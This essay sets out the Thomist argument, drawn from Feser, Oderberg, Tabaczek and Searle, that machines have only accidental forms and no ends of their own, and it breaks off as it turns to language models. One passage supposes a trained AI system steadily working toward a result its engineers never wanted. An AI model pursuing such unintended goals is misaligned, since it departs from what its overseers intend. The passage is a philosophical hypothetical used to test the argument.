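# The Thomist argument that machines have no immanent causation and no natural ends

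## The Aristotelian ideas behind the argument

Thomists argue that no machine, however capable, has purposes of its own. They are philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of his thought on Aristotle. Edward Feser, an American philosopher, is one of the argument's main defenders today. They reason that a machine is an arrangement of things rather than one thing by nature, that its activity does not benefit the machine itself, and that its computations exist only for people who interpret them as computations, so any goals it serves belong to its makers and users. Much of this summary is shorthand for ideas Aristotle developed in the fourth century BC, and the argument is hard to judge without them.

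Feser explains most of these ideas with the example of a hammock that Tarzan makes by tying together living lianas, a kind of jungle vine. The hammock consists only of vines, but on the Aristotelian view the vines are things in their own right and the hammock is not.

### Matter, form and substance

Aristotle introduced matter and form to explain how anything can change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016), he thought that every change needs something that persists through it, a lack at the start, and a form that replaces the lack. When Tarzan makes his hammock, the vines persist. They lack the hammock arrangement beforehand and have it afterwards. Philosophers call this an accidental change, and the new arrangement an accidental form. "Accidental" here means that the form is added to things that already existed and would go on existing without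 it.

In other changes, the thing that changes does not survive. When a vine dies and dries out, only its matter persists, losing the form of a vine and taking on the form of dead fiber. This is a substantial change, and the form lost or gained in it is a substantial form, the principle that makes some matter into one substance of a particular kind. A substance in this sense is a thing that exists in its own right and is one thing by nature, such as a dog or a vine. This differs from the everyday sense of the word, which is a stuff such as glue or oil.

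Form is also not the same as shape. A statue may have the shape of a man, but it cannot eat, perceive or think, so it does not have the form of a man. For the same reason, a plastic liana on a film set is not a liana.

A substantial form changes what a thing's parts are. In *Actus and Potentia*, a lecture to fellow Thomists, Freddoso (2015) explains that once a living thing has taken in elements and minerals, they no longer exist as substances. Only their powers remain, now at work in the larger whole. The water and minerals that a vine builds into its tissue are therefore no longer separate substances inside it, whereas the vines that make up Tarzan's hammock remain vines.

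Hylomorphism, named from the Greek words for matter and form, is the doctrine that physical things are compounds of the two. Aquinas held that each substance has only one substantial form, which fixes all its essential powers. Simpson notes in *Hylomorphism* that other scholastics widely rejected this view. Duns Scotus, for example, held that a human being has one form for being a body and another for being alive. Present-day Thomists side with Aquinas.

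### The four causes

For Aristotle, a cause is whatever answers a "why" question about a thing, and he recognized four kinds. Only one of them, the efficient cause, is close to what people now mean by "cause." The questions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, except for the final cause, where the encyclopedia's question is "What is its good?"

| Cause | Question | The vine | The hammock |
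|---|---|---|---|
| Material | What is it made out of? | Living tissue | Vines |
| Formal | What is it? | A liana | Vines in a hammock arrangement |
| Efficient | Where does the change come from? | A parent vine | Tarzan |
| Final | What is it for? | Rooting, drawing up water, climbing to the canopy | Giving Tarzan a place to nap |

In living things, three of the answers tend to coincide. A vine comes from another vine, and a seedling grows into a mature vine, so the form is both the source of the process and its goal. The answers differ for the hammock, since Tarzan, who made it, is not a hammock, and no hammock ever produced another.

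### Nature and art

In *Physics* Book 2, Aristotle distinguishes things that exist by nature from products of art, meaning skilled making of any kind. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, air, fire and water) exist by nature. Each has within itself a source of motion and rest, where "motion" includes growth and alteration as well as movement from place to place. A bed or a coat has no such source insofar as it is a bed or a coat. A dropped bed falls because its material is heavy, and a log would fall for the same reason.

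Aristotle illustrates the important qualification "considered as" with a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but he does not know medicine by virtue of being a patient, since he merely happens to be a doctor as well. Aristotle says that some artificial products can likewise have a source of change inside them without having it in virtue of what they are. On his terms, therefore, finding a part inside a machine that moves or repairs it would not be enough to show that the machine has a nature.

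The best-known example in the chapter comes from an earlier thinker, Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what grew would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that a bed's real nature is its material and that the carpenter's arrangement is incidental. Aristotle uses the example but does not accept that a thing's nature is simply its matter. He argues that form has a better claim to be its nature, because a thing is more properly what it is when it is fully realized than when it is only potentially so. He also points out that human beings come from human beings, although beds do not come from beds. The Thomist needs both points, since the argument requires a vine's form to be a nature but not a bed's.

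Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, restates the contrast between natural things and artifacts in three ways. One is Aristotle's own, which distinguishes them by the source of their change and stability. A liana sinks roots, draws in water and grows toward the canopy because of tendencies within it. The hammock Tarzan makes from lianas keeps its shape only while he keeps re-tying and pruning it. As Feser (2014) points out in *Welcome to the machine*, he never has to intervene to keep the vines functioning as vines. The need for upkeep is probably better treated as a symptom of being an artifact than as the definition, because a steel chair can hold its shape for decades without attention and is still an artifact.

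The contrast can also be stated in terms of form. The vine has a substantial form, while the hammock has an accidental one. Feser identifies a substantial form by whether the whole has properties and powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. The hammock has no such properties or powers. It can bear a sleeping man because the vines are strong, and it counts as a hammock because Tarzan intends it to be one.

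Finally, the vine and the hammock can be contrasted by their ends, the goals toward which things tend or which they serve. The vine's ends are intrinsic because it has them by being what it is. The hammock's end is imposed, since the vines serve as a bed only because Tarzan arranges and uses them as one. According to *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley's Argument from Design*, Feser's recent terms for these two kinds of teleology (directedness toward an end) are his own and not Aquinas's.

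Feser holds that these three contrasts are connected, but that form and end come in opposite orders in the vine and the hammock. The vine's form comes first. Because it is a liana, it tends toward rooting and climbing, and its powers let it do so. The hammock begins with an end in Tarzan's mind. He wants somewhere to sleep, so he ties the vines in a particular way, and the knots give the hammock the power to hold him up.

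Whether a thing has a substantial or an accidental form does not depend on whether a human being made it. Feser says that a new breed of dog and water made in a laboratory both have substantial forms, while a pile of stones at the foot of a hill has only an accidental form, even though nobody piled it up. In this debate, "artifact" therefore means only a thing whose accidental form some mind imposed for a purpose. The pile of stones is an aggregate, a collection with neither a substantial form nor an imposed purpose. If Tarzan forgets about his hammock and the vines die, come untied and drop in a tangle, Feser would call the tangle an aggregate too. Even if it happened to hold back water, it would not be a dam, because nobody put it there for that purpose.

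Feser treats machines the same way he treats the hammock. The true substances in a watch are the bits of metal, and they are substances only as metal, not as gears. Metal has its own tendency to conduct electricity and to bend under a hammer, but not to tell the time.

### Ends without consciousness

Feser (2015) writes in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner* that roots are for taking in water and nutrients and for keeping a tree steady. He says anyone can find this out by observing how mature, healthy trees behave, without first settling where trees came from. In the same sense, copper has a tendency to conduct electricity. Neither the tree nor the copper is aware of its tendencies. When Feser says what a vine is "for", he doesn't mean that it wants something or that somebody designed it.

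Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge*, sorts intrinsic ends into at least five levels. The lowest is the bare tendency of a cause toward its usual effect, such as the tendency of the phosphorus in a match head to produce flame. The next two are inorganic processes with several stages, such as the water cycle, and plant life. Only the top two levels, animal life and human thought and action, involve consciousness. Feser believes that all natural ends depend ultimately on God, but he treats that as a further conclusion that needs its own argument. A vine's ends come directly from its substantial form, and an atheist can recognize those ends as well as anyone.

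Aristotle's own defense of natural ends focuses on living things. He asks why front teeth regularly grow in sharp, for tearing food, and back teeth broad, for grinding it. An opponent might answer that the material processes of growth produce the teeth and that their usefulness is a coincidence. Aristotle replies that coincidence cannot explain a regular match between an animal's teeth and its needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is an argument to the best explanation and does not prove that natural ends exist. The argument does not appeal to beliefs or desires, and in *Physics* Aristotle also finds the relation of means to end in plants, though it is less highly organized there.

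Copper is a harder case. Aristotle thought that lifeless bodies have natural motions (fire rises), but he also insisted that an end is what is best, not merely what comes last, and it is not obvious what good conducting electricity does for copper. Several commenters on Feser's *Blade Runner* essay raised a related worry, that "copper tends toward conducting" seems to add nothing to "copper regularly conducts". Thomists usually answer that a cause is always a cause of something in particular, and that without some directedness nothing would explain why it has this effect rather than another, or none. That may be right, but it establishes only a minimal kind of end, one that involves no benefit to anything.

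The argument about machines requires a stronger idea, the Thomist distinction between two kinds of causation. Immanent causation is activity that begins in an agent, ends in the same agent and is for that agent's sake, as when a vine feeds itself and grows. Transeunt (or "transient") causation is activity whose effect is in something else, as when fire heats water. The hardest requirement for immanent causation to meet is that the activity be for the agent's sake, which David Oderberg, another present-day defender of substantial forms, particularly emphasizes.

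### Who accepts these ideas

Scholasticism was the philosophy of the medieval universities. Philosophers who wanted to continue it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries called themselves neo-Scholastics, and the name now also covers their successors, including Feser. In a review of Feser's book *Aristotle's Revenge*, Johnson suggests calling his project "neo-neo-Scholasticism" and doubts that it has much to do with Aristotle's own texts. Replying to a different critic in *A further reply to Glenn Ellmers*, Feser (2019) readily grants that the book is more about the broad Aristotelian tradition than about Aristotle himself. This hardly matters for the argument about machines, since the ideas could be true whoever first held them.

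Most philosophers today do not accept substantial forms. The doctrine quickly lost its following in the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers such as Robert Boyle set out to explain the behavior of bodies by the motions of small particles. Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's first secretary, praised Boyle for having "driven out that drivel of substantial forms". Simpson describes the physicalism that dominated analytic philosophy in the last century as a descendant of Boyle's view. Freddoso, who opposes that outlook, concedes that many English-speaking philosophers still regard plants and animals as aggregations of more basic things. Hylomorphism has recently regained some support, and Simpson lists Kit Fine, Kathrin Koslicki, Robert Koons and Oderberg among those who hold some version of it. These versions differ, and a philosopher can find the concepts of matter and form useful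 without agreeing with Aquinas about either.

Feser replies to the particle theorists that even if everything were just atoms in various arrangements, the distinction between substantial and accidental forms would survive, because the atoms would have substantial forms and everything larger would have accidental ones. This saves the distinction but does little to help the argument against machines. In such a world the vine, like the hammock, would have only an accidental form, and a Thomist could no longer say that organisms have something machines lack.

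## The argument, premise by premise

In numbered steps, the Thomist argument about machines runs as follows.

1. A machine has only an accidental form.
2. Only a substance has intrinsic ends as a whole.
3. A machine's activity is transeunt, whereas living, sensing and understanding are immanent.
4. Computation is observer-relative, meaning that a physical process computes something only because someone interprets it that way.
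5. So any end a machine serves comes from its makers or users.

This reconstruction combines parts from several philosophers. Feser supplies the premises about form and ends, and also writes at length about computation. Oderberg supplies the account of immanent causation. Mariusz Tabaczek, who teaches at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, applies the idea of imposed ends to AI. Premise 4 comes from John Searle, an American philosopher of mind who is not a Thomist.

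Thomists use this material to argue both that machines have no ends of their own and that machines do not think. These conclusions rest on different premises, though people often conflate them. Showing that a machine does not think would not show that it has no ends, since a vine has ends and does not think.

### What the premises mean

Under premise 1, computers are artificial objects, like Tarzan's hammock. Feser lists them with tables, paintings and automobiles, and says that the causal powers of such objects reduce to those of their parts. On this view, what a computer can do depends on the powers of its silicon and copper, together with the intentions of the people who arranged them.

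Premise 1 could be true merely by definition. In a passage of *Aristotle's Revenge* that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, Feser describes the view that natural objects are like machines, and "therefore" lack substantial forms and intrinsic ends. If lacking a substantial form is part of what "machine" means, nobody can dispute premise 1, but we also learn nothing from it about any particular device. To support the argument, it has to be a claim about the computers people actually build.

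Premise 2 rules out only a further end that belongs to the computer "as a whole", in the way that climbing to the canopy belongs to the whole vine. The copper in the computer keeps its own tendency to conduct electricity. If intrinsic ends follow from a substantial form, a thing without such a form has no intrinsic ends of its own. Feser's example of the water cycle is a little awkward here because a cycle is not a substance, though a Thomist can say that the tendencies belong to the water.

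Premise 3 draws on an idea Oderberg defends, that living things are the things capable of immanent causation. A loom turns thread into cloth, which benefits whoever wants cloth. When a person comes to understand a proof, the change is in that person and benefits them. Writing the proof down is a further act with an effect outside the writer. Machines do act on themselves in a loose sense (a laptop cools its own processor with a fan), so the premise depends on the requirement that immanent activity be for the agent's own sake.

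Premise 4 relies on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains and molecules, and things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* explains this distinction and reports that Searle puts the computation that machines carry out in the second group. Feser makes a similar point about a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2019), he says that apart from its designers' intentions, the computer is "just a bunch of sticks moving around", and that the currents in an electronic computer have no more meaning than those in a toaster.

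But Feser accepts premise 4 only if nature is matter without forms or ends, as the "mechanical philosophy" of Galileo and Descartes held. In the abstract of his paper *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016), reprinted on the blog Man Without Qualities, he says that Searle's objection to computation in nature is unanswerable on that view, but that an Aristotelian can rebut it. Since Thomists are Aristotelians about nature, they cannot simply adopt Searle's claim that all computation is observer-relative. They need the narrower claim that computation in machines is observer-relative, and the obvious support for it is premise 1.

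### Why machines would have no ends of their own

The conclusion about ends needs only premises 1 and 2, together with three steps that usually go unstated:

- (a) A thing with only an accidental form is not a substance.
- (b) Every genuine end is either intrinsic to the thing that has it or imposed by some mind.
- (c) The minds that impose ends on a machine are those of its makers and users.

Step (a) follows from the definitions. Together with premises 1 and 2, it implies that a machine, as a whole, has no intrinsic ends. The further claim that a machine's ends come from people also requires steps (b) and (c).

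Step (b) matters most when a machine seems to pursue something that nobody gave it. Suppose engineers train a system and it steadily works toward a result that none of them wanted or foresaw. The Thomist can say that this result is not a genuine end, and that the system is like the tangle of dead vines that happens to hold back water. Searle uses the term "as-if" intentionality for cases such as water that "wants" to reach the bottom of a hill, and Feser compares this to the way an aggregate can seem to have a purpose.

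Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, gives a different answer. He grants that new dispositions emerging in AI systems might seem to qualify as rudimentary natural ends, but replies that they still derive from ends engineers introduced, and that a system which is only an artifact has its goal-directedness accidentally. On this answer, the unwanted goal is real but derived from the engineers' ends, whereas on the as-if answer there is no real goal.

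A Thomist can't replace this argument with the shorter one that machines have makers and so their ends must be their makers' ends. In *God is an Artificer*, a reply to Feser, the Oxford Dominican theologian Gaine points out that Aquinas himself compares God to a craftsman and creatures to his products. Human craftsmen give accidental forms to material that already exists, while God also gives substantial forms, and intrinsic ends with them. On this account a vine has a maker and also has ends of its own. The argument still needs premise 1, because whether a thing has its own ends depends on which kind of form its maker gives it.

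Premises 3 and 4 support the conclusion less than one might expect. Feser says copper has an intrinsic end, even though its conducting is not immanent activity. By his own standards, then, a machine whose activity is entirely transeunt could still have ends. It would only lack the sort living things have, whose fulfilment is good for the thing itself. This is a narrower conclusion than that machines have no ends at all, though it may well be what most people are asking about when they ask whether a machine has goals of its own.

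Premise 4 is useful against the reply that a chess program has the end of winning, since that goal is written in its code. If the program exists only relative to people who interpret the machine's states as a program, so does the goal. Premises 1 and 2 would already rule out an intrinsic end of winning, so premise 4 is extra support.

### Why machines would not think

Thomists have several ways to argue that machines do not think, and these use different premises.

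One argument begins with form. In his essay on the film *Blade Runner*, Feser considers replicants, manufactured workers who look and behave like human beings. If they have only accidental forms, he says, they are rational only in the sense in which a statue has eyes, and their apparent rationality is a projection of their programmers. This argument uses premises 1 and 4 and also assumes that only a substance can have the power of reason.

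Another argument uses premise 3. If understanding is immanent and nothing a machine does is immanent, then no machine understands. The argument is valid, but anyone who thinks that machines understand will reject the premise that nothing they do is immanent, since they would count a machine's understanding as an immanent activity. The Thomist therefore needs a reason for calling all machine activity transeunt that doesn't assume machines cannot understand.

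A third way begins with computation. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) relies on Searle's point that algorithms respond to the physical features of symbols and not to their meanings. This point does not appeal to substantial forms or immanent causation. Arguments of this kind depend on the assumption that if a machine thought, its thinking would consist in its computing. Searle himself says that the brain does no information processing of its own, and that specific biological processes in it cause intentionality and sometimes consciousness. He says this in a summary of his paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, which a reader copied out beneath Feser's *Science, computers, and Aristotle* (2017). So premise 4 alone would not rule out a manufactured device that thought because of some physical process other than computation.

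Feser's *Immortal Souls* (2024) makes a different argument. According to *A robust philosophical defense of the immortality of the soul* (2024), a review by the philosopher Sam Nicholson in Catholic World Report, Feser argues that human thoughts have determinate content and that people can reason in formally exact ways, as in a geometric proof. He holds that matter by itself is never determinate in this way. For example, everything a pocket calculator does fits the rule for addition, but it also fits a rule that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the calculator to handle. Feser concludes that the intellect is immaterial, and Nicholson thinks the same arguments rule out genuine thought in AI.

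This argument does not depend on any of the five steps. It would apply equally to a purely material organism and a computer, whether or not either had ends of its own. Tabaczek's case against AI with a fully human mind similarly rests on the immaterial soul, which he says grounds intellect, consciousness and free will. Someone could reject the immaterial intellect and still accept everything Feser says about vines and hammocks.

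One can also derive the conclusion about thought from the conclusion about ends by adding a premise about what thinking requires. Feser notes that a thought about the Eiffel Tower is about the tower in its own right, while the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" gets its meaning from people who use it to express that thought. He compares the thought's built-in directedness to a substance's intrinsic ends, and the sentence's borrowed directedness to an artifact's imposed ends. If thinking requires built-in directedness, and a machine as a whole has none, then the machine does not think.

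### Who argues what, and where

| Claim | Main defender | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have only accidental forms | Feser | *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*; *Aristotle watches Blade Runner* |
| Only substances have intrinsic ends as wholes | Feser | *Aristotle's Revenge*; *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* |
| Life, sensation and understanding are immanent | Oderberg | His work on the nature of living things |
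| Computation is observer-relative | Searle; Feser, on a condition | *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*; *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* |
| The ends of AI systems are imposed | Tabaczek | *Virtuous AI?* |
| Machines do not think | Feser | *Immortal Souls*; *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* |

*Aristotle's Revenge* probably comes closest to bringing the materials together. It has sections on living substances, on what life is, and on whether computation is intrinsic to physics, including one on Searle's critique, but they are in separate chapters of a book about the foundations of science. Feser's much shorter 2023 essay on substance and intentionality applies the ideas of accidental form and imposed ends to computers, but doesn't discuss immanent causation. For a detailed treatment of machine intelligence, he refers readers to chapter 9 of *Immortal Souls*.

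### What Thomists need not claim

None of the five steps sets a limit on what machines can do. Feser says that more data or a better algorithm would only produce a more convincing simulation of intelligence, so his argument allows the simulation to become very good. Tabaczek finds arguments from AI's present shortcomings less convincing than arguments from its nature, because the technology changes quickly. He thinks AI systems could plausibly develop stable new dispositions through learning, and suggests that a medical system that judged well what treatment a patient needed might have a kind of "machine" prudence.

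*Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (Menuge 2025) argues that there are things machines cannot do. Menuge believes in an immaterial soul but leans toward Augustine's view of it more than Aquinas's. In one of Menuge's examples, a machine caught in an infinite loop cannot recognize the loop and break out without outside intervention. Engineers can try to build a counterexample, and Menuge discusses monitoring software that might detect the loop. A successful counterexample would not count against the five-step argument, since a machine could break out of every loop it met and still have only an accidental form. A machine's mistakes don't support the argument either.

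Thomists also don't have to say that everything people make lacks a nature. Feser thinks the replicants' biological material and close resemblance to human beings may point to an organic unity that robots lack. If so, the replicants would have substantial forms, and it would be much more plausible that they really sense and reason. They would then be rational animals, and so, for Feser, human beings "with very exotic origins". If engineers built something with a substantial form, a Thomist could accept that it had ends of its own, but would no longer call it a machine.

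## Whether a computer is one thing or an arrangement of things

Premise 1, that a machine has only an accidental form, needs a test that an actual device could pass or fail. Feser's test is whether the whole has powers that do not reduce to those of its parts.

Eleonore Stump, a philosopher known for her work on Aquinas, gives a more exact version. Marmodoro and Page report in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts* (2016) that she calls a whole emergent if its properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually outside the whole. On her view, substances are emergent and artifacts are not.

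### Water, plastic, watches and computers

In *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics* (2013), Stump contrasts an axe with a water molecule. The axe's power to push down one pan of a balance is the sum of the powers of its head and handle. In a water molecule, each hydrogen atom shares a pair of electrons with the oxygen atom, which leaves the oxygen end slightly negative and the hydrogen end slightly positive. The positive end of one molecule can attract the negative end of another, forming a weak link called a hydrogen bond. These bonds give water its strong surface tension and much of its ability to dissolve things. The powers of separate hydrogen and oxygen atoms, added together, do not include the power to form these bonds.

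Nineteenth-century philosophers drew a similar line. John Stuart Mill pointed out that if one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up as far north and as far east as each force would have carried it alone. George Henry Lewes called such effects resultant, and seems to have coined "emergent" for effects that do not add up in this way. The favorite examples of emergent effects came from chemistry.

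Feser thinks plastic, glass and Styrofoam each count as one thing because they have powers of their own. He considers a watch an arrangement of things. Its gears push one another because they are hard and have teeth, and it tells the time only because people read it. He puts computers in the same class.

A computer seems to pass Stump's version of the test. No single transistor can multiply two large numbers, and neither can a bucket of a billion loose ones. Marmodoro and Page raise this objection, and add that a compass, an astrolabe and the Antikythera mechanism (an ancient Greek geared device for astronomical calculation) would pass too. Stump acknowledges part of the problem when she admits that Styrofoam looks like an artifact but seems closer to water than to axes. Feser can accept that result because he counts Styrofoam as a substance, but he can't accept that computers are substances.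 So either "irreducible" has to mean something stricter than "more than the parts could do singly", or something other than the test has to rule out computers.

### Parts that exist only virtually

The test of irreducible powers is only one way to tell substantial forms from accidental ones. In *Form, Substance, and Mechanism*, the historian of philosophy Robert Pasnau points out that Aristotelians never agreed on what substantial forms were and drew the distinction in several ways. On one proposal, which some attributed to the twelfth-century philosopher Averroes, a substantial form belongs to something that otherwise exists only potentially, while an accidental form belongs to something that already actually exists. Stump uses this contrast to explain Aquinas, for whom a substantial form organizes prime matter (matter considered without any form) and an accidental form modifies a complete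 thing.

On the Thomist view, the minerals a vine takes in must stop being substances, because otherwise the vine's form would only rearrange complete things and would be accidental. Rooney (2023) calls this doctrine controversial. Aquinas says that the ingredients of a true mixture remain in it by their power and not in actuality, since otherwise the result would be a jumble. Thomists say that such ingredients exist virtually in the whole. Hydrogen, for example, exists virtually in water. It contributes to what water can do, and an electric current will bring it back as a gas, but the water does not contain a gas that would burn if lit.

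In a machine the parts keep their own forms. Copper on a circuit board conducts as copper does anywhere else. Aquinas's example is a saw. The craftsman chooses iron because iron is hard enough to cut, and the form of the saw has no part in making it hard. Marmodoro and Page build their account on passages like this one. In their term, a substantial form "descends" into a thing, so that it is responsible for what each part is as well as for how the parts fit together. A cat turns its food into the kind of flesh and bone cats have, but a computer's design doesn't turn anything into silicon, which the designer picks for properties it already has.

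This test excludes computers much more convincingly than the test of powers does, but it must concern how the parts exist while the whole lasts, not just whether they can be recovered. Aquinas thought that the elements reappear when flesh decays, yet he denied that they were actually present in the flesh. Chip-making also includes real changes of material. Manufacturers add traces of phosphorus to silicon, and each phosphorus atom gives up an electron that can then move through the crystal. A Thomist might reasonably say that the treated silicon is a new substance, as Styrofoam is, but that would not make the chip, the board and the fan one substance.

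The doctrine is also open to objection in its account of natural substances. An MRI scanner works by detecting the hydrogen nuclei in a patient's body, most of them in water. A skeptic will ask what it adds to say that the hydrogen is present only virtually if its nuclei are there to respond to a magnet. The Thomist can answer that a nucleus is not a hydrogen atom and that virtual presence is supposed to preserve such powers. Feser also believes that quantum mechanics, on its most natural interpretation, describes parts as existing virtually in wholes. But many people who accept the physics would describe a water molecule as three atoms bonded together, which would make water more like the axe than Stump allows.

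### Baked bread and other things people make

Long before Feser allowed that laboratory water and new breeds of dog have substantial forms, Aquinas had made the same concession about bread.

Aquinas makes this exception in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* on the Eucharist, the Christian sacrament in which, Catholics believe, the substance of bread becomes the body of Christ while its appearances stay the same. The article *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament* considers the objection that bread is artificial, so its form is an accident and should remain along with the other accidents. Aquinas replies that art can make a thing with a substantial form, "not by its own power, but by the power of natural energies". For bread, that power is the fire that bakes the flour and water. His other examples are frogs and snakes, which he thought art could also produce.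 In *On Alchemy*, a short text on artificially altered water, he makes the same exception, saying that artificial forms are accidental unless art applies the right agent to the right material, such as fire to something that burns.

The philosopher Michael Rota concludes that Aquinas counts some artifacts as substances in virtue of their form, contrary to the usual reading that he counts none. Marmodoro and Page accept that bread has a substantial form but call it a "deficient" substance, because no natural process of development leads to a loaf and a baker has to bring the ingredients and the fire together. The Eucharist gave Aquinas a theological reason to want bread to be a substance. He also had a non-theological reason, since baking changes the dough throughout and every part of a loaf is bread.

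Rota's reading need not be a problem for Feser, who uses "artifact" only for things with accidental forms and so would not call bread one. On Rota's reading, though, we can't deny that a computer is a substance just because people built it. The Thomist has to say that the natural forces at work in a chip factory, including heat and chemical reactions, produce new materials but never a new whole. I doubt many engineers would disagree with that as a description of current hardware, but it is a claim about a manufacturing process, and a different process could make it false.

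Feser also distinguishes substances from artifacts by whether their ends are intrinsic or imposed. Marmodoro and Page object that this gives no guidance on whether the froglike tendencies of a frog made by a magician are its own or imposed by the magician. Feser's discussion of *Blade Runner* suggests an answer, because there he separates what a thing is from where it came from.

Feser leaves open whether the film's replicants are robots or true substances, because they are fictional and the film is ambiguous. He leans toward the second view because they are physically so similar to human beings that apparently even an X-ray could not tell them apart, which is why the detective in the film has to use a psychological test. Likewise, if the magician's frog is a frog all the way through, its tendencies are its own. A robot that behaved just like a replicant but had motors and circuit boards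 inside would not count as a true substance. For Feser, then, a thing's internal makeup may be evidence of a substantial form, but its ability to converse well is not.

### How strictly to read "irreducible"

The test of powers still needs a definite meaning, and it is hard to find one that gives Thomists the results they want.

Suppose a power is irreducible only if nobody could work it out even from complete knowledge of the parts, their arrangement and how they interact. A computer fails this test, since engineers design computers from this kind of knowledge. Water probably fails too, because chemists can calculate the molecule's uneven charge from its nuclei and electrons. Anyone who thinks biochemistry will eventually explain how a vine grows will expect the vine to fail as well. Suppose instead that a power is irreducible if the parts do not have it individually. The vine then passes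 easily, and so does software, since no single instruction in a chess program can play chess.

Stump answers the first half of this dilemma by pointing out that "the properties of the parts" is ambiguous. It can mean the properties the atoms have in isolation or the properties they have once they are organized into a molecule. The molecule's power to form hydrogen bonds depends on the atoms as organized, but that description of the atoms already includes their organization, which is what Aquinas means by form. A chemist who explains water by its arranged parts therefore hasn't shown that water has no form.

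This seems to me a good defense of counting water and a vine each as one thing. But it doesn't exclude computers, because an engineer who explains a computer by its arranged transistors also includes the arrangement in the explanation.

Two other accounts of emergence help show how much more a Thomist needs. Timothy O'Connor and John Ross Churchill, whose account Stump discusses, hold that emergent properties are basic features of the whole and that the laws of particle physics need supplementing to account for them. Mark Bedau's "weak" emergence is far less demanding. A weakly emergent power follows from facts about the parts, but in such a complicated way that one can derive it only by simulating the process step by step. For example, an ocean wave moves water molecules, but its activity is just the combined activity of the molecules in it.

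Computers fit Bedau's account almost perfectly. Someone who knows the program, the input and the state of the memory can in principle work through everything a computer will do, but running the program is usually the only practical way to find out. Stump says that Aquinas requires more. On his account, a particle in a water molecule may move because the molecule as a whole exercises a power, and the powers particles have in isolation do not explain the movement. She adds that she is comparing Aquinas's view with its rivals and has not argued that it is true.

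Other philosophers in the tradition have tried to specify the extra requirement. Simpson argues that a composite thing has irreducible powers that affect how nature unfolds only if its form transforms its matter, so that the powers of the parts are grounded in the whole. Machines clearly do not meet this requirement. A transistor switches at the same voltage whether the computer is playing chess or adding up a payroll, and it would do the same on a test bench. It is less clear whether organisms meet it. Biochemists routinely take enzymes out of cells, and the enzymes do much the same work in a test tube, which at first sight suggests that they did not get their powers from the organism. A Thomist can reply that an enzyme outside the cell has become a substance with similar powers, but this reply comes from the theory, and the experiment does not specifically support it. Sadasivan, who is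 sympathetic to this program, says it is an open question whether the forms of "thermal substances", roughly bodies with thermodynamic properties such as temperature, bring about the causal powers that the theory requires.

Koons, in *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism*, makes a different addition. He says a substantial form is a power that a structure confers on the elements, not merely the structure itself, and that this power causes the whole to come into being and persist. The layout of a computer's circuits gives them many powers, but not the power to produce a computer or keep it in existence. This is a clear reason to treat a vine and a laptop differently, but it no longer relies on irreducible powers in general. It relies on this particular power, so the comparison would depend on whether machines can maintain themselves.

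### Oderberg on ants, lichens and slime molds

In "The Great Unifier", his chapter in Simpson, Koons and Teh's collection *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science* (2018), David Oderberg argues that form explains the unity of an organism. He does not look for a single measurable mark of that unity. He says a biologist could no more discover form than a physicist could discover the existence of matter. In his view, philosophers infer form because something has to account for the difference between an organism, an organ that serves it and a collective of organisms.

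Oderberg illustrates the inference with ant colonies. A colony divides labor and behaves in coordinated ways, and some biologists have called it a superorganism. Oderberg replies that each ant already has its own substantial form, which makes it an independent thing with its own anatomy and development. If the colony also had a substantial form, the ants would be its organs, and what an organ is depends on the organism it serves. Each ant would then be both independent and dependent in the same respect, which is a contradiction. He concludes that the colony is not a substance, however coordinated its behavior.

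Oderberg considers several cases that seem to fall between a single organism and a collective. A lichen is a fungus living in close partnership with algae or bacteria. He counts it as a collective because the partners reproduce separately and, as far as anyone knows, most of them can live on their own. In cellular slime molds, starving amoebae gather into a mass that moves and produces spores, but each amoeba keeps its own membrane, so Oderberg calls the mass a colony. A plasmodial slime mold is one large cell with many nuclei, and he thinks it is a genuine organism. He suspects that all apparent borderline cases among living things reflect gaps in our knowledge, but he is more willing to accept vagueness outside biology.

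He does not discuss computers in these pages, but the argument about ants also applies to them. If the copper and silicon in a computer are already substances, the computer cannot itself be a substance. It is like the cellular slime mold, in which each member keeps its own boundary. A graphics card also differs from a heart, though both are useless for their normal purpose outside the whole. A removed heart stops being living tissue unless someone cools it or supplies it with oxygen, while the card's materials stay the same even after years in a drawer.

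Oderberg also rejects Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz's proposal that an organism needs a "master part", such as a nervous system, that controls the processes of the rest. A computer's central processor looks like a candidate for that role. He objects that a very early vertebrate embryo has no nervous system but is still an organism, and that in a plant the "master part" turns out to be everything except the sap. If he is right, central control is not what makes an organism one thing, and finding it in a machine would do little to show that the machine is one thing.

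The argument about ants depends on the premise that an ant is an individual substance. Oderberg says that if anything is an individual substance, an ant is, and few people will disagree. The case of a piece of copper is more doubtful. Someone who thinks the copper is just a collection of atoms will not agree that it has a substantial form that could conflict with a computer's form. For slime molds and bacterial colonies, Oderberg says that one should look at all the characteristics of a thing and judge whether it is unified. That is sensible advice for classifying slime molds, but it is less help against an opponent who applies the same test to a computer and concludes that it is unified.

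### Which thing a language model would be

So far "the computer" has meant a box on a desk. With a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, it is not even clear which object the question is about.

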